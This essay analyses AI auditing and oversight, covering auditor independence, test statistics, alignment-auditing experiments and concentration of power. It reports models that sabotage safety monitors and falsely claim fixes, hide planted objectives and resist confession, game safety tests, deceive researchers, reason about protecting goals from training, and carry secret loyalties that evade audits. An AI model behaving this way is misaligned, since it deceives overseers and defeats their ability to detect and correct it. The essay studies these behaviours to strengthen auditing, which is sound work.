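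Licensing could exclude auditors who are incompetent or have conflicts of interest without changing who pays. Avani Desai, chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, complains that September's White House accord asks for independent assessments without defining who may conduct them or what independence requires. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) points out that a firm could help design a company's safety controls and then judge them. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent reviews of auditors' work. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so it would gain if companies had to buy from accredited firms. Her objection is still sound, because two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality.

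Established firms could write the entry requirements for auditors to suit themselves. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American civil liberties group, has warned of capture and "regulatory moats", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). For example, requiring ten years' experience in financial auditing would admit large accountancy firms and exclude most of the people who know how to test a model for deception. California will have to set requirements for its new register of AI auditors. Testing applicants on models with planted flaws would be fairer than counting their years in the profession.

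Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between AI companies and auditors. In such a small field, this would substantially reduce the supply of auditors. If evaluators hired 60 people a year and half came from AI companies, a two-year wait would keep about 60 qualified people from working as auditors at any time. A narrower rule could let former OpenAI staff audit Anthropic immediately but make them wait before auditing OpenAI. This would exclude fewer people, but it would not address the conflict of interest of an evaluator who hopes to work at Anthropic next.

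Legal liability would deter leniency only if someone were likely to discover it. Suppose an honest bad report has a 30% chance of costing an auditor a client worth $500,000 in future profit, an expected loss of $150,000. If she would owe $1 million in damages when a false clean report was exposed, leniency would still pay unless the chance of exposure was above 15%. In Gujarat, the colleges re-checked 20% of readings. A government institute could similarly repeat a random sample of private evaluators' work on frontier AI, provided it did not compete with them for contracts.

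Insurers could also pay for audits, since they lose money if an audit misses a risk they have covered. Brundage and colleagues think this option deserves particular attention, though they recommend no single model because there is so little evidence. The insurance industry has an interest in the idea, and the paper was co-written by staff of the AI Underwriting Company, a specialist AI insurer that also donates to AVERI. Insurers' interests match the public's only up to the limit of the policy. An insurer that would pay at most $100 million has no financial reason to care whether an accident causes $100 million of damage or $10 billion. It also has little reason to look for harms that nobody is likely to sue over, such as a hiring tool that quietly rejects older applicants.

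The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) raises a similar concern about the audits that the industry proposes, which mostly address catastrophic risks and may miss harms to civil rights. It warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people, and gives New York's hiring law as an example of a system whose scope is too narrow.

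The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would place outside evaluators inside frontier companies, and OpenAI supports it. Miranda Bogen, who directs CDT's AI Governance Lab and once led responsible AI strategy at Meta, argues that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". The Gujarat results support her, because honest readings led to cleaner water mainly at the factories that the pollution board was prepared to shut down.

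## Auditing models for misaligned behaviour

Auditing a model for misalignment is harder than testing hiring software for bias. An auditor testing hiring software knows which two rates to compare, and every applicant adds to her evidence. There is no agreed unit for measuring a model's aims, and a misaligned model may behave well almost all the time and misbehave only in a situation the auditor did not think of. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained a model to give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and to treat everyone else normally. An auditor could chat with this model for weeks without noticing the bias if she never mentioned Anthropic.

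### What clean tests can rule out

Suppose the auditor can at least recognise misbehaviour when she sees it. She runs n independent tests, and the model misbehaves in none of them. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 clean tests, the failure rate could still be 3 in 10,000, or 300 failures in a million uses. An auditor would need about 3 million clean tests to lower that bound to one failure in a million uses. If a model tried to switch off its monitoring in one of every 10,000 tasks, as in the earlier example, more than a third of auditors who ran 10,000 tests would see no attempt.

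Common faults take far fewer trials to rule out than rare ones. *CORE-RL* (2026), which uses the same formula, calculates that about 45 trials without a failure are enough to show with 90% confidence that a system fails less than 5% of the time.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change someone's mind about a model. Suppose a model produces harmful output either once in 100 prompts or once in 200, and the two rates seem equally likely. After 520 clean prompts, the size of one public test set, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If the possible rates are instead once in 1,000 and once in 2,000, it falls only to about 43%. Kaur compared eight test suites with this standard and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

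Readers can do this arithmetic only if the developer publishes the number of tests. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a failure rate of 0%, reported without a denominator or rounding rule, does not establish that there were no failures. A rate of 0.4% rounds to 0% at the nearest whole percent but would mean 4,000 failures in a million uses.

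The 3/n bound also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Suppose a coding agent sabotages one in every 100 tasks that involve safety monitors and does everything else properly. If a tenth of its real work involves monitors, it will commit 1,000 acts of sabotage in a million tasks. An auditor whose 10,000 tests happen to include no monitors will find no sabotage and conclude that there are at most 300 acts per million tasks. Rewording 100 prompts 100 times each does not help much, because the result is closer to 100 independent tests than to 10,000.

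An auditor who actively searches for harmful behaviour can learn more from fewer tests than one who runs a fixed list of prompts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a tester's methods have a 90% chance of drawing harmful behaviour out of an unsafe model and a 10% chance with a safe one. If she tries once and fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A fixed list would need roughly 4,400 prompts without a harmful response to provide as much evidence about a harm that occurs once in 1,000 prompts. But the tester has to know those two percentages, and she can learn them only by trying her methods on models whose faults are already known.

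### Planting a fault to test the auditors

Researchers plant faults in models and ask auditors to find them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue an aim and then to conceal it. The aim was reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Sheshadri and colleagues recount that four teams investigated the model without knowing the aim, and three found it. This is encouraging, but four teams are a small sample, and auditors in such exercises know there is something to find.

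People also cannot repeat an auditing game once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes how the company replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can start afresh for every run. Working alone under realistic conditions, an agent found the hidden aim 13% of the time and tended to stick to its first idea. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

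Pooling the agents' results helps less than one might expect, because somebody would still have to recognise the right theory among the reports. If ten agents each had an independent 13% chance of finding the aim, at least one would find it about 75% of the time. Anthropic had also used this game while developing the agents, so the agents' results on it may be unusually good.

A later Anthropic experiment also included harmless models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. When an auditing agent asked one saboteur to repair a crashing safety monitor, the model disabled the monitor's detection of misalignment and reported that the problem was fixed.

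Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to judge all five models after the agent had produced about 2,100 test conversations with them. He identified every model correctly and was more than 97% sure about the three saboteurs. The agent's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of them. The agent had flagged the sabotage in individual conversations with the other two, but those conversations got lost among thousands of others, many showing milder misbehaviour.

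Bias audits depend on averages, but averages are a poor guide to misaligned behaviour because they can hide rare cases. If 20 conversations out of 2,100 each score 10 for sabotage and the rest score 1, the average is 1.09. Bowman found the sabotage by reading the highest-scoring conversations himself.

The sabotaging models were fairly easy to catch because the researchers had not trained them to hide their sabotage. The experiment is good evidence that Anthropic would notice a model that sabotaged it openly, but it did not test whether the same audit would catch a model trying to avoid detection.

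### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents that described it. To make the models harder to expose, the researchers then trained each one to resist confessing, using either a milder or a tougher method, which produced four versions of each behaviour.

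The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and the researchers gave it one extra tool at a time. At the end it made ten guesses, and the researchers counted the audit as a success if any was right. They repeated this 16 times for each model and tool.

| Extra tool | Kind of access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
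| Conversations from a standard set of test scenarios | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with a second AI model writing the prompts | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with the same help | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, with the same help | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Adjusting the model's internals to make it more honest | White-box | 22.3% |

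The three best tools all worked without access to the model's internals. Having the model write the user's side of a conversation exposed its favouritism towards Anthropic especially well. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent posed as staff of different AI companies and noticed that the model treated them differently. With this tool, the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on the models with milder training against confession, whereas chat alone rarely worked.

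Without a second model to write varied prompts, the same three techniques did no better than chat. One reason is that the agent often left its tools unused, and it never tried text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Other tools misled it. The honesty adjustment often made models admit to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these. The agent also sometimes failed to follow up on good evidence. One tool for reading a model's internals picked up features related to programming competitions in a model that faked solutions to impossible programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles.

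Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Text continuation with help exposed 86.6% of the behaviours learned from documents when the training against confession was mild. When the behaviours were learned from examples and the training was tougher, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. White-box tools helped the agent a little on the easiest models but made it slightly worse on those with the tougher training.

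These percentages may underestimate the success rate of a real audit, because a stronger agent or a human expert would probably use the tools better. They may also overestimate it, because the agent knew that every model had a planted behaviour and was allowed ten guesses. AuditBench includes no models without planted behaviours, so it does not measure how often the agent would report a planted behaviour where there was none. The researchers also warn that narrow training of this kind may leave clearer traces than misalignment that develops gradually. Their main results come from a single base model, Llama 3.3.

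### Models that consider their own training

Models from American and Chinese developers can recognise safety tests and may behave differently in them, as Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*. A related problem arises earlier, during training.

In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026), Højmark and Newman of Apollo Research report that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, occasionally reasoned during standard tests of its behaviour that its developer might train on its answers. In those cases it also reasoned that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later. The researchers had not tried to provoke this reasoning, and the tests mentioned neither training nor future models.

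The published examples do not show that GLM-5.3 is misaligned, because it seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developer wanted. But a model with bad aims could reason in the same way, behaving well throughout training so that its aims were not changed, then pursuing them afterwards. OpenAI has reported similar reasoning in one of its internal models, which sometimes asked for its own output to be left out of training.

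An auditor who tests only the finished model may notice such reasoning, as the Apollo researchers did, but cannot see how it affected the model's behaviour during training. Højmark and Newman want researchers to study models throughout training and urge developers to disclose any such reasoning they find. METR could look for it in its work inside OpenAI, which includes transcripts from a large training run. But reading transcripts works only as long as models write down the reasoning that matters.

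### The release that OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its assigned task without checking back for directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Citing the Wall Street Journal, Gangwar (2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*) adds that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers during internal testing.

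This is good evidence that alignment tests can stop a release, even when a company has a strong commercial reason to go ahead. It also counts against the suspicion that companies test their models only for show. But OpenAI ran the tests, set the standard and made the decision itself. A competitor with a lower standard, like company B in the earlier example of two safety frameworks, could have released an identical model.

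We can also learn little about rare faults from this case. OpenAI's staff saw enough deception in testing to call the level high. If the model had deceived them only once in 100,000 tasks, it might well have passed.

### Whether deeper access would be enough

One response to these limits is to give auditors more access. Casper and colleagues argued for white-box access in 2024, and some later results support them. Anthropic found that its agents needed tools for reading the model's internals and searching its training data to win the hidden-aim game. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

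White-box tools are also improving. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a better way of adjusting a model's internals towards honesty. On the AuditBench models that had learned from documents, the method raised the agent's success rate from 35–39% with the original honesty tool to 83–91%. Text continuation, which doesn't require access to a model's internals, had already reached 83–87% on the same models. The paper gives no results for the models that had learned from examples, which were harder to audit.

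Permission to retrain a model slightly may be more useful than permission to look inside it. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train a small fraction of a model's adjustable parameters on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour. A model that already has the tendency learns the behaviour more easily than one that does not.

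They tried this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an openly available model that sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. None of their ordinary test prompts revealed this behaviour. When they trained 5% of the adjustable parameters on examples of it, the model showed it 64% as strongly as when they trained all of them. The figure was 0% for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier large search had not found in the model.

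With this method, the auditor still has to guess the behaviour but not the situation that triggers it, which removes one of the main difficulties. Kane and colleagues say they have not compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

The opposing view is that audits can find misalignment but never certify its absence. In 2025, Anthropic itself asked how anyone could rule out serious faults that an audit had missed. The answer depends on how often the audit would catch such a fault, and AuditBench illustrates how much this matters. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden harmful aim, and the auditor never reports one that isn't there. If the auditor would catch 86.6% of such aims, as the best tool did on the easiest models, a clean audit reduces the chance to about 1.5%. With a detection rate of 22.2%, the average on the hardest models, the chance is still about 8%. Nobody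 knows which figure is closer for a frontier model whose faults arose by accident.

"Never" may be too strong, because Kaur's limit for rare harms applies to counting clean results on a fixed set of prompts, and Kaur concludes that developers need other kinds of evidence in those cases. A method that could reliably read a model's aims from its internals would not need 3 million tests. But no existing tool comes close to doing this on the hardest AuditBench models, and researchers would have to validate any new tool on models whose aims they already knew. For now, the sceptics are right about what a clean audit can certify, but deeper access is still worth having because it helps auditors find faults.

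Cancelled models could help measure how good auditors are. Nobody set out to make GPT-6.1 Astra deceptive, so it would be a more realistic challenge than a model with a planted flaw. OpenAI could give it to outside auditors along with models it had approved, without saying which was which. The results would still overstate what auditors can catch, because a company can cancel a model only for faults that its own tests have already found.

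## Audits and data rights where power is concentrated

An auditor who finds a fault in a model still needs somebody who can make the model's owner act. OpenAI's own managers chose to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. But in the Dutch student grant case, a minister could order the agency to stop, and Gujarat's pollution board could cut off a factory's power. If a few companies or a government control the strongest AI systems, there may be nobody who can make them act.

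### Seeing without being able to change

An audit report puts no pressure on the audited company or agency until someone acts on it. Customers can act on it only if they can buy elsewhere, and regulators only if the company or agency cannot ignore them. As control of AI becomes more concentrated, customers lose alternatives and regulators lose leverage. By this argument, audits limit power only where someone else is strong enough to oppose it, so they are weakest where abuse could do the most damage.

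Suppose an audit finds that the software a hospital uses to prioritise emergency patients misses 4% of urgent cases. If a competitor's product misses 2%, the hospital can switch, so the first vendor has a reason to improve before that happens. If there is no competitor, the hospital renews the contract despite the audit's finding.

The article *Transparent to whom* concludes that nobody can hold algorithms accountable without a critical audience. Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, doubt that an audience is enough. They list ten limits of transparency and note that shaming works only on organisations that exposure can hurt. Their example is data brokers, whose business has so far survived repeated calls for openness. They also warn that people who see a corrupt practice continue after its exposure may become more cynical. Similarly, the British Uber drivers who pooled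 their data could show that their hourly pay had fallen, but they could not change how Uber set it.

An audit can come before rival power exists, because evidence can help people organise. American civic groups began testing for discrimination before they had civil rights laws to invoke, and Congress banned most housing discrimination in 1968. But those groups could publish their findings and campaign on them, which a government that controls the press and the courts can prevent.

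### AI Now's case against relying on audits

The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, objected more broadly in its 2023 essay *Algorithmic Accountability: Moving Beyond Audits* that audits, impact assessments and data access make companies follow a procedure without forbidding anything. A large company can treat the procedure as a routine business expense. Data access also leaves poorly funded researchers to find the harm that a rich company causes. An audit may show that face recognition works equally well on everyone without addressing whether the police should scan everyone at a demonstration.

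AI Now contrasts broad audits with inspections by regulators investigating a specific legal question. Australia's competition regulator, for instance, examined the travel website Trivago's algorithm to find out whether the company had misled consumers. The Federal Court later fined Trivago A$44.7 million.

The essay's most serious charge is that audits displace stricter rules. It notes that a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce told Congress in 2022 that prescriptive regulation was premature and that business supported voluntary frameworks. The charge is hard to test because nobody knows what legislatures would otherwise have passed. Audits and stricter rules can coexist, since the EU adopted the Digital Services Act, which requires audits, in the same year as the Digital Markets Act, which imposes prohibitions on the largest platforms. In California, experience with disclosure led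 to a recommendation that the state set its own safety standards. September's White House accord fits AI Now's worry better, because companies promised to hire auditors but accepted no binding limits. That month Amba Kak, AI Now's co-executive director, called for "a structure that doesn't rely on this industry's permission to do its job".

### Systems that stay inside a company or a security service

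A company can profit from its strongest model without selling it, for example by using it to trade, develop products or plan its lobbying. Outsiders cannot buy access to such a model, and people cannot ask for an explanation of a decision if they don't know a model influenced it.

California's SB 53 and the Illinois audit law cover internal use, but they concentrate on catastrophes and models that escape control. Suppose a chief executive uses an unreleased model to plan campaigns against politicians who want to regulate the company. The model does what he asks and nobody dies, so an auditor checking the company against its own safety framework could correctly report no deviation.

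Governments have a wider exemption. Article 2 of the EU's AI Act, as Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever type of organisation uses them, so the exemption also covers a private contractor working for an intelligence service. Under the Act's preamble, in DATUREX's copy, a system sold for civilian purposes also falls outside the Act when used for national security. If a police force and an intelligence service buy the same face recognition software, the Act can apply to the police but not to the service. The GDPR's preamble also excludes national security, so people whose faces the service scans cannot rely on the GDPR's access rights.

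Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published account of how a security service finds spies would help them avoid detection. National courts and parliaments can still supervise the service, but how well they do so varies by country. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* describes a tension between the exception and earlier EU case law, and the practical difficulty of separating national security from public security. A government that wants to monitor a protest has a reason to call the monitoring a matter of national security, and an auditor without access to the system cannot challenge that label.

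### Dependent auditors and the cost of compliance

Concentration also makes auditors easier to pressure. A firm that audits four frontier developers paying equal fees loses 25% of its income if one leaves after a critical report, compared with 0.5% for a firm that audits hiring software for 200 clients paying equal fees.

Audit duties might increase concentration if small companies cannot afford them. If an audit costs $2 million a year whatever the company's size, it takes 0.4% of revenue from a company earning $500 million and 0.004% from one earning $50 billion. Legislators have partly dealt with this by exempting smaller companies from SB 53's main duties and from the audits required in Illinois and under the Digital Services Act. New York's hiring law has no comparable exemption for small vendors' products.

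The evidence on drawbacks comes mostly from privacy law. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that a week after the GDPR took effect in May 2018, websites were using 15% fewer outside technology vendors for EU visitors. Websites were more likely to drop small vendors, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%, with Google and Facebook gaining share. The changes in vendor use and concentration had mostly faded by the end of 2018, but they persisted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely.

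*A Longitudinal Analysis of Corporate Data Portability Practices Across Industries* (Syrmoudis, Mager and Grossklags, 2024) found that more popular services complied better with the GDPR's right to take one's data elsewhere. The paper suggests that smaller competitors see the right as a bureaucratic burden. Popular services may also comply better because they get more requests and so have reason to automate their replies. The fear that audits protect incumbents is plausible but unproven, and the study did not measure the effect of audits. That fear is least plausible for frontier AI, where training a model is likely to cost far more than an audit.

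### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's contracts allowed the US military to use its Claude models, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth directed his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), he met Anthropic's chief executive on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

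In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the exclusion in September by two votes to one. The majority relied on the restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude, which had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract barred Claude from a military operation then under way. The majority concluded that the restrictions and the disagreement left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. It rejected Anthropic's free speech claim because the department had acted on the company's refusal of a contract term, not its support for AI regulation.

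A court in San Francisco reached a different result on a parallel designation under another law. Mealey's reports in *Anthropic Largely Prevails In Suit Over Supply Chain Risk Designation* that the court held the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case it lost. Morse expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

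An auditor could have established some of the disputed facts, such as how often Claude refused military requests and whether Anthropic could alter a model that the department was already running. But an audit compares a system with stated criteria, and the dispute was about who may set those criteria. If the auditor had found that Claude refused 3 of 10,000 lawful requests, the department would have counted the refusals as failures, while Anthropic might have seen them as evidence that a limit worked.

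Both sides could say they were resisting concentrated power. A company that can block lawful military operations has power that no voter gave it, and a government that can exclude a supplier for insisting on limits may discourage other suppliers from setting any. Without suppliers' limits, only the law would restrict how the department used a model, and the department's own lawyers would usually be the first to interpret that law, often in secret. Congress, the courts and the department's inspector general would then have to check how the department used the model.

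### Audits for hidden loyalties

Audits may still make some abuses of power harder. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways in which AI could help a small group seize control of a state. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. Someone at an AI developer could build secret loyalties into systems that others rely on. Or a few people could keep the most powerful capabilities to themselves. The paper recommends, among other measures, auditing models for secret loyalties and enforcing rules against misuse.

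A model with a secret loyalty serves one person or group while appearing to work normally. *AuditBench* showed how hard it is for auditors to detect planted aims, and *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that models with narrow loyalties can escape audits based only on their answers.

Unlike an accidental fault, a planted loyalty requires someone to change the training data or training process deliberately, and that person may have left records or needed colleagues' help. An auditor with outside-the-box access can therefore look for unexplained changes to the data or unauthorised training runs, even if she cannot find the loyalty in the model. These records help only if the culprit cannot edit them. A chief executive who planted the loyalty could also hide the evidence by choosing the auditor, limiting what she sees and receiving the only copy of her report. Sending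 the full report to a board committee and a legislature as well would let other people act on it.

Replacing employees with AI systems leaves fewer potential whistleblowers. Suppose a plot needs 20 employees and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). If AI systems do the work of 17 of them, the chance falls to 14% (1 − 0.95³). Logs that an independent body can read could partly make up for this loss, because they would record what the leaders asked the systems to do.

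Leaked records have exposed conduct that official monitoring missed, as Meta's internal documents did with the Japanese scam ads. Those documents became public about a year or more after the events, and a leak that late would not stop a coup. Still, people may be less willing to attempt a coup if they expect a leak.

### Has data portability moved anyone?

If audits need rival power, data rights might help create it. Article 20 of the GDPR entitles people to receive a machine-readable copy of the data they gave a company and pass it to another. The DMA requires the largest platforms to make such transfers easier. In theory, users who can take their data with them will leave a bad service, and newcomers will attract them more easily.

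Syrmoudis and his colleagues tested data portability by requesting their own data from 129 online services every year from 2020 to 2022. Only 16% of the services sent a compliant export in all three years. Neither the range of exported data nor the options for importing data improved.

Importing data was a larger obstacle than exporting it. In the team's 2020 survey, 27% of services sent no data by the deadline, while 77% had no way to import it. If these two problems were unrelated, a user moving between two randomly chosen services would have had about a one in six chance of transferring any data (0.73 × 0.23 ≈ 0.17). Popular services also offered more ways to import data than less popular ones, which could make it easier to move to a market leader than away from one, the opposite of what legislators intended.

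Few people try to move their data to another service. Kuebler-Wachendorff and Luzsa (2021) found in *The Right to Data Portability* that consumers barely knew the right existed. Someone who does move her photographs to another social network still leaves her friends behind. A chatbot user could take her old conversations to a competitor, but this would not help the competitor pay for the computing power it needs to train a better model.

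The DMA's main duties took effect only in March 2024. In April 2026 the European Commission's *Review highlights Digital Markets Act remains fit for purpose* (2026) listed among the law's benefits that Europeans can transfer their data when they switch services and choose other browsers and search engines. People may have these options without using them. To show that the law moved market shares, the Commission would have to separate its effect from other changes. If a small browser's share rose from 10% to 13% in the EU and from 10% to 12% elsewhere, the law might explain one point of the increase but probably not all three. How to make such assessments is still under discussion, including in *Assessing and Improving the DMA’s Impact* (2026) from the think tank CERRE.

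There is good evidence that portability worked badly under the GDPR, and none so far that it has shifted market shares under either the GDPR or the DMA. The DMA may still do better, because it puts stronger duties on fewer companies. Many respondents to the DMA review wanted the law to cover AI and cloud computing, but according to Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes*, the Commission will concentrate on enforcing the existing duties.

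### What structural tools add

Structural tools change who holds power or what they may do with it. Each can do things an audit cannot but brings its own danger.

| Tool | What it can do | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Stop a company from training or releasing a model until it meets a standard | Officials can favour some companies and punish others |
| Competition law | Ban a dominant company from favouring its own products, block a merger or break the company up | Cases are slow, and more competitors may mean a faster race |
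| Separation of powers | Let a court or legislature overrule the officials who use a system | It fails if one group controls every branch |
| Public ownership | Remove private owners and their commercial reasons for secrecy | The government gains the power that the owners lose |

Competition law is the clearest example of a tool that can stop a practice an audit would only reveal. An audit of Amazon's marketplace could have shown how the company used data about the independent sellers it competes with. In December 2022, Amazon settled an EU competition case by agreeing to stop using that data for its own retail business. But competition law does little about a government that misuses AI, and breaking up a frontier developer would increase the number of companies auditors have to monitor.

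Separation of powers is the main protection against abuse of power by a government, but courts can be slow. The Pentagon's 180-day deadline for removing Claude passed on 2 September, about three weeks before the appeals court ruled. Courts, licensing authorities and parliamentary committees also need facts. Audits can supply them, and these bodies can act on the findings. This cooperation matters more under public ownership, because a government that owned the strongest models could cite national security to keep auditors out.

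Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If each supplier has an independent 2% chance of selling a model with a secret loyalty, an army that relies on one supplier has a 2% chance that all its AI systems are disloyal. With three suppliers, the chance that at least one model is disloyal rises to about 6%, but the chance that all three are disloyal falls to 1 in 125,000. Better audits could reduce the 2%, and having several suppliers limits the damage when an audit misses a disloyal model.
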